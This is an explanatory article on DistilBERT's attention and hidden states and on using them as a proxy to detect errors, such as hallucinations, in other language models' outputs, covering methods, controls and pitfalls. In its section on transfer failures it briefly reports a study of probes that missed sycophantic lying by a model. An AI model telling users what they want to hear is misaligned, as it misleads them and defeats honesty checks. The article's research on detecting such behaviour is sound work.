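# Attention and activation analyses of DistilBERT as diagnostics of language-model outputs

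## DistilBERT, its attention weights and its activations

DistilBERT is a small neural network for analysing text. Victor Sanh and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that distributes machine-learning models, released it in October 2019 as a compressed version of BERT, a network Google researchers had published a year earlier. It has about 66 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), few enough to run on a phone. It takes in a whole text and predicts a missing word or, after further training, a label such as "positive" or "negative". It is not built to compose prose. Its parameters are public, so anyone can run it and record the intermediate numbers it computes.

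An *activation* is any number a network computes while it processes a text. *Attention weights* are the activations that set how much information flows from one word to another. Some researchers inspect these numbers to explain DistilBERT's own outputs, for instance why it labelled a particular film review negative. Others use them to examine text written by a different language model, the *generator*. If the generator's internals are inaccessible, researchers can pass its text through a *proxy model* whose internals are accessible, such as DistilBERT, and study the activations there. What they can learn from activations and attention weights depends on how the network computes them, which is easiest to see by following one sentence through it.

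### From words to vectors

The model's public description, Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base model (uncased)*, includes the test sentence "Hello I'm a [MASK] model," where [MASK] marks a gap for the network to fill.

A tokenizer first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The "uncased" version converts the text to lowercase, splits it at punctuation and looks up each piece in a fixed vocabulary of 30,522 entries. It splits a word missing from the vocabulary into smaller pieces that are in it. Hugging Face's *DistilBERT* documentation gives "##" as the prefix for a piece that continues a word, so "tokenization" becomes "token" and "##ization". The tokenizer then adds the special tokens [CLS] at the start and [SEP] at the end. The test sentence becomes ten tokens: [CLS], hello, i, the apostrophe, m, a, [MASK], model, the full stop, [SEP].

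Next, the network replaces each token with a vector, a list of 768 numbers. It looks up one vector for the token's vocabulary entry and another for its position in the text, then adds the two. It then applies layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales the 768 numbers to a standard average and spread, then applies a learned adjustment. The result is the token's *embedding*. At this stage, "model" has the same vector in every sentence where it is in eighth place. The other tokens affect its vector only in the six layers that follow. Each layer has an attention step, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each token's vector separately.

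### The attention step

Each layer contains 12 *attention heads*, parallel units that mix information between tokens. All of them follow a formula that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, set out for the transformer, the family of networks to which BERT and DistilBERT belong. For a DistilBERT head it is:

softmax(QKᵀ / √64) V

Q, K and V are tables with one row per token and 64 columns. A head uses three sets of learned parameters to turn each token's 768 numbers into a query (a row of Q), a key (a row of K) and a value (a row of V). The superscript T swaps K's rows and columns, so that multiplying Q by the result gives the dot product of every query with every key. A dot product multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results. For a text of n tokens, this gives a table of scores with n rows and n columns. The head divides every score by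 √64, which is 8. The softmax function then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the row's total, which gives positive attention weights that add up to one in each row. Multiplying these weights by V gives a weighted average of the value vectors for each token.

For example, suppose a text has three tokens, and the first token's query gives dot products of 16, 8 and 0 with the three keys. Dividing by 8 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107, so the weights in the first token's row are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The head's output for the first token is 0.665 times the first value vector, plus 0.245 times the second, plus 0.090 times the third.

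Without the division by 8, the same row would have weights of about 0.9997, 0.0003 and one ten-millionth, and the head would in effect copy a single token. Vaswani and colleagues note that if the numbers in a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then a dot product over 64 of them has variance 64, so scores of 8 or 16 above or below 0 would be common. They suspected that softmax at such extremes leaves training almost no gradient, the signal that shows which way to adjust the parameters. Dividing by 8, the square root of 64, brings the variance back to 1.

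The full n-by-n table of weights for one head and one text is an *attention map*. Each row belongs to the token receiving information and each column to a token supplying it. Every row sums to one, so a head has to distribute a full unit of weight even for a token to which it contributes nothing useful. The weights also leave out the value vectors, so a weight of 0.665 on a token whose value vector is close to zero changes very little. This is one reason researchers dispute whether attention weights explain a model's output at all.

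After the averaging, the layer joins the 12 heads' outputs end to end (12 times 64 is 768 again) and multiplies the result by another learned table. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues show in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that this is equivalent to giving each head its own output table and adding the 12 results, so it makes sense to speak of a single head's contribution, or to remove one head and leave the other eleven in place.

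### Hidden states as a running sum

What the heads produce does not replace a token's vector. The network adds it to the vector that entered the layer. In the source code that Hugging Face publishes, a layer that receives the vectors x carries out two operations:

a = LayerNorm(x + Attention(x))

h = LayerNorm(a + FeedForward(a))

The feed-forward step expands each token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a function that moves most negative values towards zero, and compresses the result back to 768. Each token's output vector h is its *hidden state* after that layer. Most studies of DistilBERT's activations examine hidden states.

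Each step adds to what was there before, so a hidden state can be seen as a running sum of the embedding and all the contributions so far. Elhage and colleagues call this sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel through which a head copies information from one token's stream into another's, where it stays unless a later layer removes it. They wrote about GPT-type models and left out layer normalisation, reasoning that it can be absorbed into neighbouring parameters when it comes at the start of each layer. DistilBERT, however, normalises the sum itself, twice in every layer. An early contribution is still present at the end, but it has been rescaled a dozen times by amounts that differ from token to token. This makes raw sizes hard to compare across layers.

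### What comes out

For the missing-word task, a final stage converts the last hidden state of the [MASK] token into 30,522 scores, one per vocabulary entry, and softmax converts these into probabilities. Hugging Face's description of the model lists the top five words for the test sentence as "role" (0.053), "fashion" (0.040), "business" (0.035), "model" (0.035) and "modeling" (0.018). The fourth produces "Hello I'm a model model", which illustrates the network's limits. Together the five account for only 18% of the probability, and the rest is spread over thousands of other words.

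For classification, developers replace that final stage with a small new one that computes one score per label from the last hidden state of [CLS]. They then train the whole network further on labelled examples, which is called *fine-tuning*. A *frozen* model keeps its original parameters. The best-known fine-tuned version, *distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english*, classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Microsoft's model catalogue lists its accuracy as 91.3%, compared with 92.7% for BERT.

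Fine-tuning matters particularly for the [CLS] vector. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, warn that BERT's [CLS] vector is not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning. BERT's original training used that vector for only one task, judging whether two passages followed one another, and DistilBERT's training left that task out. A researcher who uses the [CLS] vector of a frozen DistilBERT as a summary of a text is therefore relying on a vector that was never trained for that purpose.

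### Encoders and decoders

In the test sentence, "role", "fashion" and "business" all fit well before "model", which comes after the gap. DistilBERT can use "model" to fill the gap because each token's row in an attention map covers the whole text, in both directions. A transformer that works this way is an *encoder*. GPT-type models are *decoders*, which set the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, making its weight exactly zero. A decoder predicting the missing word could use only "Hello I'm a". For a ten-token text, all 100 weights in an encoder's attention map can be above zero, compared with at most 55 in a decoder's.

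Because decoders attend only to earlier tokens, they can learn to predict each next token and then produce text one token at a time. An encoder cannot learn this way because the word it had to predict would be visible to it, directly or through neighbouring words. Devlin and colleagues instead picked 15% of the tokens at random and trained BERT to recover them, after replacing 80% of those with [MASK] and 10% with random tokens and leaving the other 10% unchanged. They also made the smaller version of BERT the same size as OpenAI's first GPT so that they could compare the two. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, this version averaged 79.6 and GPT averaged 75.1. The main difference in design was that BERT attended in both directions, but the training tasks also differed.

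DistilBERT has a basic limit as a proxy model because most current generators are decoders. When DistilBERT processes a text that one of them wrote, about half of the weights in each attention map run from a word to a later word. The generator had no such connections when it chose the earlier word.

### How Sanh and colleagues made DistilBERT from BERT

The "distil" in DistilBERT refers to knowledge distillation, which trains a small model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of a large one (the teacher). Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, named the method and explained why it works better than training the small model on correct answers alone. A good image classifier shown a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one still many times larger than it gives "carrot". The ratios among the probabilities of wrong answers carry information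 about how the teacher generalises, which the correct label alone does not include.

Hinton and colleagues make those small probabilities larger by dividing all scores by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax. With T at 2, the scores 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example give 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186 instead of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. In another variant, the smaller network's training data contained no 3s. After the researchers corrected a single parameter that made it predict "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

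Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, applied the method to a general-purpose language model. They kept BERT's design but halved the number of layers from 12 to 6 and removed two small components for handling pairs of sentences. They kept the vectors at 768 numbers because they had found that narrowing them saved less computing time than removing layers. Since the widths matched, they could also copy every second layer of BERT into DistilBERT as its starting parameters. They then trained DistilBERT on the same text as BERT, English Wikipedia and a collection of unpublished books, for about 90 hours on eight graphics processors.

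Training minimised a weighted sum of three losses, or measures of error. The distillation loss compares the student's softened probabilities for a hidden word with the teacher's. In "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful [MASK]", BERT gives high probabilities to "day" and "life" but also some probability to "future", "story" and "world", and the student is trained to match the whole distribution. The masked-language-modelling loss, carried over from BERT, depends only on the probability the student gives to the word that was hidden. The cosine loss trains the student's hidden states to point in the same directions as the teacher's. Sanh and colleagues retrained the model without each loss in turn and measured the change in its GLUE score. The score fell by 2.96 points without the distillation loss, 1.46 without the cosine loss and 0.31 without the masked-language-modelling loss. It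 fell most, by 3.69 points, when they kept all three losses but started from random parameters.

| | BERT (base size) | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 6 |
| Attention heads | 144 | 72 |
| Numbers per hidden state | 768 | 768 |
| Parameters | 110 million | 66 million |
| GLUE, average score | 79.5 | 77.0 |
| Inferring whether one sentence follows from another (RTE, part of GLUE) | 69.3 | 59.9 |
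| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDb), accuracy | 93.46% | 92.82% |
| Time for one GLUE task on an ordinary processor | 668 seconds | 410 seconds |

Sanh and colleagues described DistilBERT as 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT, while retaining 97% of its performance. DistilBERT has half of BERT's layers but more than half of its parameters, because it kept the full vocabulary table of some 23 million parameters. The 60% refers to the amount of text processed per second; the time for a given job fell by 39%. The 97% is an average over the GLUE tasks. DistilBERT came close to BERT on sentiment but lost more than nine points on inference between sentences, which suggests that the missing layers mattered more for some kinds of task than for others.

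DistilBERT was trained to match BERT's predictions and the directions of its hidden states, but none of the three losses compares attention weights. A finding about a particular BERT head therefore has to be tested again in DistilBERT. The training procedure also can't guarantee the claim in Hugging Face's model description that DistilBERT learns "the same inner representation" of English as BERT. Checking that claim requires experiments that alter the internals of both models.

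### Present use, and what one pass yields

DistilBERT is old and tiny by 2026 standards, but people still use it heavily where a text classifier that needs little compute is good enough. In May 2026, Hugging Face's *DistilBERT release*, the company's page for the original versions, listed 17 million downloads for the basic English model and 3.47 million for the film-review classifier. Researchers also still use DistilBERT as a standard point of comparison. For example, *Annotate Rhetorical Relations with INCEpTION* (2025) fine-tuned it on hand-labelled passages to classify how one piece of a text relates to another, and compared the results with BERT's.

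DistilBERT suits the analyses that follow because the complete record of a pass is small enough to handle. Wang, Turko and Chau (2021), who present a tool for drawing attention maps in *DODRIO*, count 144 maps of n by n weights for each text of n tokens that BERT processes. DistilBERT has half as many layers and produces 72. Hugging Face's software returns them on request, together with seven sets of n hidden states, one for the embeddings and one after each of the six layers. The ten-token test sentence yields 7,200 attention weights and 53,760 numbers in hidden states. Queries, keys, values and the 3,072 numbers inside each feed-forward step are also activations, but the standard output omits them, so a researcher has to add code to capture them.

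The number of attention weights grows with the square of the text's length. At 512 tokens there are nearly 19 million, compared with fewer than 3 million numbers in the hidden states. DistilBERT can't process more than 512 tokens because its table of positions has only 512 rows. [CLS] and [SEP] take up two of them, which leaves 510 tokens for the text, or somewhat under 400 words of ordinary English. Anyone with a longer document has to cut it short or divide it into pieces, and no attention weight connects words in different pieces.

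## Deciding what to compare and which model the result describes

The model that produced an output determines what DistilBERT's attention weights and activations can show about it. Suppose the DistilBERT film-review classifier labels "Thin plot, but I loved every minute" as positive. DistilBERT computed that label, so the cause lies somewhere in its recorded attention weights and activations. A researcher can test a guess about the cause by altering one of these values and seeing whether the label changes.

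If a chatbot wrote the sentence and the researcher wants to know how it produced it, DistilBERT is only a proxy model. Its attention maps show how DistilBERT processed the finished text, and changing them can't change what the chatbot wrote. The maps give results about the text, but a claim about the chatbot needs further evidence.

### Why a proxy adds no information about the generator

A frozen DistilBERT always gives the same activations for the same tokens. If two generators both write "The capital of Australia is Canberra", DistilBERT's attention maps and hidden states are identical for both sentences. One generator may have learned the fact while the other produced it by chance, but the activations can't distinguish these cases because they depend only on the words.

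The general form of this argument is the *data-processing inequality*. Write G for the generator (its identity, or its internal state while writing), S for the text and R for DistilBERT's activations. R depends on G only through S, and therefore

I(G; R) ≤ I(G; S)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, used the inequality to prove that BERT's vectors cannot tell a researcher more about the grammar of a sentence than the sentence itself does. They also showed that the full set of vectors loses nothing, provided no two sentences ever give exactly the same vectors. Summaries of the vectors, such as an average, can lose a great deal.

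Suppose generator A gives a certain reply to a prompt 3% of the time, and generator B gives it 1% of the time. A researcher who thought A and B equally likely before seeing the reply should then put the chance that A wrote it at 75%. Running the reply through DistilBERT doesn't change that figure. Now suppose A gives a second reply 1% of the time and B gives it 3% of the time, and DistilBERT's attention is, on average, equally spread out for both replies. A researcher who kept only that average could not tell the replies apart and would be back at 50%.

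### What a proxy can still do

A text can contain information that is hard to extract. For example, whether a summary is faithful to an article depends entirely on the two texts, but counting their words will rarely settle it. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) defines information relative to an observer who has only a limited number of examples to learn from. Under this definition, processing a text can increase what the observer learns from it, which violates the data-processing inequality. A proxy model helps because its earlier training taught it to represent text in useful ways.

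Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, measured how much a proxy can help detect hallucinations, which in their study are statements that the generator's source passages do not support. They used RAGTruth, a collection of responses from six generators in which human annotators marked the unsupported parts. They passed each response, with its question and source passages, through a frozen model that had not written it. They then averaged the hidden states of the response's tokens at a middle layer and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on 15,090 of these averages.

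On 2,700 other responses, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894 across four proxies. AUROC here is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen response with a hallucination above a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. When Rathmayr and colleagues asked each proxy whether the response contained anything unsupported, its answers scored only 0.418 to 0.728. The text was the same both times, so the information was much easier to extract from the hidden states. However, they tried only one wording of the question, and a better one might have narrowed the gap.

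The probe detects a relation between a response and its sources, but it does not show what happened inside the generator when it made an error. DistilBERT may not do as well as the four proxies, because they have 3 to 14 billion parameters, at least 45 times as many as DistilBERT, and the longest test inputs are about 2,700 tokens, more than five times DistilBERT's limit.

### Reading the generator's own internals

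The inequality does not limit a generator's own hidden states in this way, because the generator produces the text from them. They might hold information that the text lacks, such as how close two candidate words were in probability. Researchers can look for this information only in models whose parameters are public.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, made the most direct comparison. They gave questions to three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and recorded their hidden states before they answered. They then trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own states or another model's. Across all questions, a model's own states gave no consistent advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a sign that Llama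 will fail is usually also a sign that Qwen will.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore scored the same probes only on questions where the two models' results differed. On factual questions, probes of a model's own states now outperformed outside probes in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but they closed only about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. In mathematics they still had no advantage. A plausible reason is that whether a model has stored a fact depends on its own parameters, while the difficulty of a mathematical problem can be detected with any competent model. This suggests that a proxy misses only a small amount of information about factual recall.

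In one comparison, the outside model did better than the model that wrote the text. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tried to locate the token at which a hallucination begins in text by Mistral-7B. Their best classifier scored 0.242 on the hidden states of SmolLM2, a model a quarter of Mistral's size, and 0.221 on Mistral's own. Guessing would score 0.005 on their measure, which combines precision and recall. The evidence is thin because it comes from one training run and only 57 tokens where a hallucination begins, and two of the five classifiers did better on Mistral's own states.

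Attention weights also carry some information about whether an answer is correct. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, computed one minus the sum of the squared weights in each row of an attention map. The result is close to zero when a token puts almost all its weight in one place and rises as the weight spreads out. It is 0.49 for the row of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 worked out earlier, and 0.67 for three equal weights. Answers were wrong more often when the weights were more spread out. Averaged over all heads, this number predicted correctness without any training, with an AUROC of 0.736 across five models and five datasets.

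A probe that gave each head its own weight raised the score to 0.867 on the datasets it was trained on. On other datasets, its score fell by 0.131 and was no better than that of the plain average. Ostmeier and colleagues argue that probes on hidden states transfer worse, but their figures conflict. They report a drop of 0.299 for hidden states but also a transferred score of 0.739, which would imply a drop of about 0.13.

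Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, treated attention maps as images. They grouped the maps from every head of StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, by similarity of shape. Using only these groups, they predicted whether StarCoder2 had completed a line of Java correctly. Their predictions were right 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the type of completion, on samples where half the completions were correct.

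The highest scores come from *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026), which is not fully comparable with the other studies. It trained linear probes on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and reached AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000. But the datasets supplied both the true and the false answers, so each model was in effect a proxy, processing text it had not written. The scores show that each model's hidden states distinguish true answers from false ones in these datasets. They do not establish whether the same signs would appear when the model makes its own errors.

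*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared the wording of true and false answers in HaluEval, one of the datasets Aiersilan used, without running any language model. The comparison scored 0.98. It requires the correct answer, so it could not serve as a detector, but it shows that the two kinds of answer differ in style. A probe that scores 0.998 on HaluEval may therefore have learned to recognise that style rather than whether an answer is true.

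### Failures to transfer

A detector that has found a general sign of error should keep working when the subject changes, but most of these detectors do not. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested an earlier claim that fewer than 0.1% of the units in a model's feed-forward layers reliably predict hallucination. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, they trained classifiers on such units in five models and six domains, including law, finance, science and general knowledge. The average AUROC was 0.783 when the classifiers were tested in the domain they were trained on, but 0.563 in a different domain, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

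Probes for truthfulness can fail more badly. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, but most failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which the model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on another special form of lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, which means it usually ranked true and false statements in the wrong order. A single probe trained on all the kinds of data did well on each of them, so they share some signal that training on one kind did not find.

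Rathmayr and colleagues' proxies had mixed results. Without further training, their probes scored 0.837 to 0.943 on HaluEval's question-answering section but only 0.643 to 0.704 on its summaries, even though RAGTruth also contains summaries.

Results on RAGTruth also conflict. Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran 22 detection methods on it, and all scored between 0.43 and 0.57. They used 500 responses and trained on 400 of them, whereas Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090. One of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probes had 49,164 inputs, far too many to fit reliably to 400 examples. The shortage of data probably explains much of the difference in results, but nobody has yet run both procedures on the same responses.

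### Choosing a version of DistilBERT

To explain why the film-review classifier gave a label, a researcher has to inspect that fine-tuned network, since the original DistilBERT did not produce the label. When DistilBERT is a proxy for studying another model's outputs, a frozen model is usually the better choice. Its parameters were set before anyone collected the texts, so any difference between two sets of activations must come from the texts.

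Fine-tuning a proxy to tell generator A from generator B, as many detectors of machine-written text do, makes it more sensitive to differences between them. But that training changes the hidden states to separate the two groups, so their separation afterwards provides little information beyond the classifier's accuracy. The attention maps also describe a network fine-tuned for this one task.

Every text also has to go through the same model version with the same settings. Dropout, a training technique that sets random activations to zero, has to be switched off. Numerical precision matters too. Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally stored numbers at different precisions in training and testing, which lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16.

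### Pairing and matching the texts

If generator A answered questions about cooking and generator B answered questions about law, the difference in topic alone will make DistilBERT's activations differ. Giving both generators the same prompts and comparing their replies to each one removes differences in the topic and difficulty of the prompts.

Differences in question difficulty can mislead even when a study covers only one generator. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) predicted whether a 2.6-billion-parameter model would solve logic puzzles from its hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.758. But the model gets hard puzzles wrong more often, so a probe can predict success just by recognising which puzzles are hard. On a further 1,164 puzzles, simple facts about the question, combined with the model's confidence in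 the words it generated, predicted success about as well as the hidden states did.

Kirin then compared right and wrong answers to the same puzzle, to hold difficulty constant. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, so some of the signal was about the particular attempt. A separate language model fine-tuned on the same 48 tokens did about as well, so much of the signal was also visible in the text.

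Replies paired by prompt can still differ in length, which affects almost everything DistilBERT computes. A token that spreads its attention evenly gives each token a weight of 0.1 in a ten-token text and 0.002 in a 500-token one. DistilBERT's attention will therefore seem more diffuse for a model that writes longer replies, whatever the topic. Researchers can cut both replies to the same number of tokens, or compare only replies of similar length. Rathmayr and colleagues found that length alone predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.664, but their best probe's score fell only from 0.894 to 0.881 when they compared responses within each of ten length bands.

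Limits on reply length can distort the labels too. When Kirin allowed the model 224 tokens for each school mathematics problem, 60.6% of its answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that could be scored were correct. Many of the answers counted as wrong under the shorter limit had been cut off before they were complete.

Formatting needs the same care, because chatbots often mark headings with hash signs and bold type with asterisks, and DistilBERT's tokenizer turns each of these into a token that can attract attention. The tokenizer discards line breaks, and the uncased version also discards capitals, so differences in layout may be only partly preserved. Stripping the markup from both sets of texts solves the problem, unless the researcher wants to study formatting. Similarly, if one generator's brevity is part of the question, matching the texts for length removes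 the difference being studied, so it makes sense to report results both with and without matching.

### A word-count baseline and an untrained network

A researcher should check how well plain word counts classify the texts before concluding that DistilBERT's activations detect anything. The usual method, TF-IDF, counts the words in each text and gives less weight to those that occur in most texts. A simple classifier trained on these weighted counts, using the same training and test texts, shows how well the texts can be classified by vocabulary alone. If it does as well as the activations, there is no reason to prefer an explanation in terms of attention heads.

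Vocabulary often explains more of a result than one would expect. Pimentel and colleagues tested how much BERT's vectors help in labelling a word's part of speech, beyond knowing which word it is. Their estimates favoured BERT in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, which clearly depend on context, BERT was ahead in every language, but by at most 12%.

Another control is an untrained DistilBERT, which has the same design but random parameters. It still assigns a different vector to each vocabulary entry and each position, so its activations vary with wording and length. In principle, they even preserve the whole text, since random vectors practically never coincide. A probe on the untrained network may therefore score above chance, and only the trained model's improvement over this score can reflect what it learned about language. One random network may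 be unrepresentative, so it is best to average over several.

Randomly chosen components can work as well as deliberately selected ones. Gupta and Buscaldi selected "critical" layers by measuring where factual and hallucinated text differed most. When they later tried one random set of layers in SmolLM2, their probes detected the start of a hallucination with equal or better precision and recall, so the signal was not specific to the layers they had selected.

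Katzy and colleagues gave random tokens to a trained network, StarCoder2, rather than real input to an untrained one. Few of the usual attention shapes appeared, and some square patterns common with real code were absent. A shape that persists on random tokens is probably the head's default behavior and gives little information about the text.

### Holding out prompts and generators

Researchers test a probe on texts it was not trained on. If they split the texts at random, replies to the same prompt can end up in both the training and test sets, and the probe can learn the prompt's topic and appear to generalise. Kirin reports that this error inflated the results of an earlier paper on the same model. All replies to a prompt should therefore go in the same set. Margins of error should also treat the prompt as the unit, because replies to the same prompt are not independent observations.

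A claim about generators in general also requires testing on a generator that was absent from training. In RAGTruth, all six generators responded to the same 2,514 sets of source passages. If a researcher removes only GPT-4's responses from the training data, the passages GPT-4 will be tested on remain there, because the other five generators responded to them too. Rathmayr and colleagues therefore held out the generator and its test prompts together. The average AUROC changed by only 0.003, and they estimated that an unfamiliar generator probably lowers AUROC by no more than about 0.02. All six generators date from 2023, so the result may not hold for the much stronger models of 2026.

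### Testing 72 heads at once

When two generators do not differ, a test at the usual 0.05 level still has a 5% chance of a false positive. Testing all 72 of DistilBERT's attention heads would therefore produce an average of 72 × 0.05 = 3.6 false positives, even if the generators were identical. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁷², or about 97.5%. A paper that reports three "generator-specific heads" on this basis has found fewer than the number expected by chance.

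The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. For 72 heads the threshold becomes about 0.0007. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, even though heads in the same network are not independent. The count has to include everything the researcher tried:

| What the researcher tests | Number of tests | Expected false positives at 0.05 | Bonferroni threshold |
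|---|---|---|---|
| One measure for each head | 72 | 3.6 | 0.0007 |
| Three measures for each head | 216 | 10.8 | 0.0002 |
| Each of 768 hidden-state numbers after each of 6 layers | 4,608 | 230 | 0.00001 |

Ashuach and colleagues used Holm's refinement of the Bonferroni correction, which gives the same protection against false positives but misses fewer real differences. For 72 heads, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/72, the next smallest with 0.05/71 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

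Permutation tests suit paired replies well, but strict thresholds require many shuffles. The researcher randomly swaps the two generators' labels within each pair, recalculates the difference, and repeats this many times to see how often chance produces a difference at least as large as the real one. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, which is too large to pass the threshold for 72 heads. Passing it takes at least 1,439 shuffles. Vaddi and Vaddi ran 10,000 for their main result, but only 20 for each individual classifier because retraining required a lot of computation. With 20, no p-value can fall below 0.048, so none could be significant after correcting for even two tests.

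Alternatively, an analyst can use half the prompts to find the most promising head and the other half to test that head alone. Because this is a single test, the ordinary 0.05 level applies. However, each stage has only half the data, which matters most when the difference between the generators is small.

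## Extracting and summarising attention maps

Extracting DistilBERT's attention maps takes only a few lines of code, but several common mistakes produce plausible numbers instead of an error message. A wrong padding or dropout setting affects every later measurement, so it makes sense to check the maps before summarising them.

### From a text to a checked map

The researcher first runs each text through the tokenizer and saves the list of tokens, because the attention maps are tables without row or column labels. [CLS] and [SEP] have to stay in the input, even if the analysis later ignores them, because they are part of DistilBERT's input format.

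A text of more than 510 tokens needs splitting into windows, each with its own [CLS] and [SEP]. A 1,200-token text fits into three windows of 510, 510 and 180 tokens, but the cuts separate neighbouring words, and the last window is much shorter than the others. Starting a new window every 255 tokens gives four overlapping windows, and any two words up to 255 tokens apart share at least one of them. However, most words then appear twice, while those near the start and end of the text appear once. Windows from the same text are not independent observations, so the researcher should average their results into one value per text before running any statistical test.

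To process several texts together, the software pads the shorter ones with [PAD] tokens. An attention mask marks each real token with 1 and each [PAD] with 0. Before the softmax, the library adds minus infinity to the scores for [PAD] tokens, which makes every weight on them exactly zero. However, each [PAD] token still has its own row, which spreads weight over the real tokens. If a 100-token text shares a batch with a 400-token one, 300 of the shorter text's 400 rows belong to padding. An average over all the rows would mostly describe the padding, so the researcher has to delete those rows first.

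*Attention backends*, part of Hugging Face's documentation for version 5.12 of its Transformers library, warns of another mistake. Some researchers build the full mask table themselves and fill it with the decimals 1.0 and 0.0, which the library adds directly to the scores. Adding 0 to the score of a [PAD] token leaves it unchanged, and adding 1 to the score of a real token only multiplies its exponential by 2.718. The [PAD] tokens therefore still receive some of the attention in every row, and nothing looks wrong because the rows still sum to one.

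The setting output_attentions=True requests the weights, but it is no longer enough by itself. The library has several implementations of the attention step, and most of them do not return any weights:

| Implementation | What the code returns alongside the heads' output |
|---|---|
| eager | The full attention weights |
| sdpa (the default) | Nothing |
| FlashAttention | Nothing |
| flex_attention | One number per token and head on a graphics processor; nothing on an ordinary processor |

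The faster implementations save memory by never storing the full n-by-n table of attention weights. Loading the model with `attn_implementation="eager"` makes it slower but doesn't change what the heads compute, apart from rounding. With `flex_attention`, Hugging Face's code returns the logarithm of the softmax total, which is easy to mistake for attention weights. For the earlier row with scores of 2, 1 and 0, this value is ln 11.107, or 2.41, which doesn't show how the three weights differ.

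Older tutorials can be misleading about how to extract attention weights. When Hugging Face introduced the sdpa option for BERT, the notes to the change, *Add support for sdpa*, described an automatic fallback to eager whenever a user requested attention weights. The current sdpa code returns no weights and only issues a warning that recommends eager.

Software for running large models at scale has the same limitation. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) checked which activations they could record from Qwen3-0.6B, a small decoder, in a widely used serving program. They could record hidden states, queries, keys and values, but recording attention weights would have required modifying the program's fast attention code. In DistilBERT, a researcher who has only the queries and keys can recompute the weights from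 the softmax formula, although switching to eager attention is simpler.

With eager attention selected, DistilBERT returns six tables, one per layer, each containing 12 maps for every text. Every row of a map should sum to one, apart from rounding error. If the sums are clearly off, dropout is the likely cause, because Hugging Face's DistilBERT code returns the weights after the dropout step. In training mode, at the default rate, dropout sets each weight to zero with 10% probability and divides the remaining weights by 0.9. If it removes the middle weight from the row 0.665, 0.245, 0.090, the result is 0.739, 0 and 0.100, which sums to 0.839. If it removes nothing, the row sums to 1.111. Calling the model's eval() switches dropout off. Row sums can't reveal a padding mistake, so the researcher should also check that every [PAD] column contains only zeros.

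Analysing attention between words also requires combining the weights for words that the tokenizer splits. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found in *What Does BERT Look At?* that BERT's tokenizer split about 8% of the words in their data. For each split word, they summed the attention weights to its pieces and averaged the weights from them. For example, if the weights from another word are 0.20 to "token" and 0.10 to "##ization", the combined weight to "tokenization" is 0.30. Each row of the merged map still sums to one.

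### Entropy, distance and shares

Even a short text gives thousands of weights, so researchers usually reduce each map to a few numbers. Write aᵢⱼ for the weight that token i gives to token j in a text of n tokens. *Attention entropy* measures how evenly a token spreads its weight:

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ ln aᵢⱼ

A weight of zero adds nothing to the sum. The head's entropy is the average of Hᵢ, the entropy of row i, over all rows. For example, the row 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 has an entropy of 0.271 + 0.345 + 0.217 = 0.83 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Entropy for three tokens ranges from zero, when one token has all the weight, to ln 3, or 1.10, when the three weights are equal.

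The mean distance measures how far away in the text the attention goes:

D = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ |i − j|

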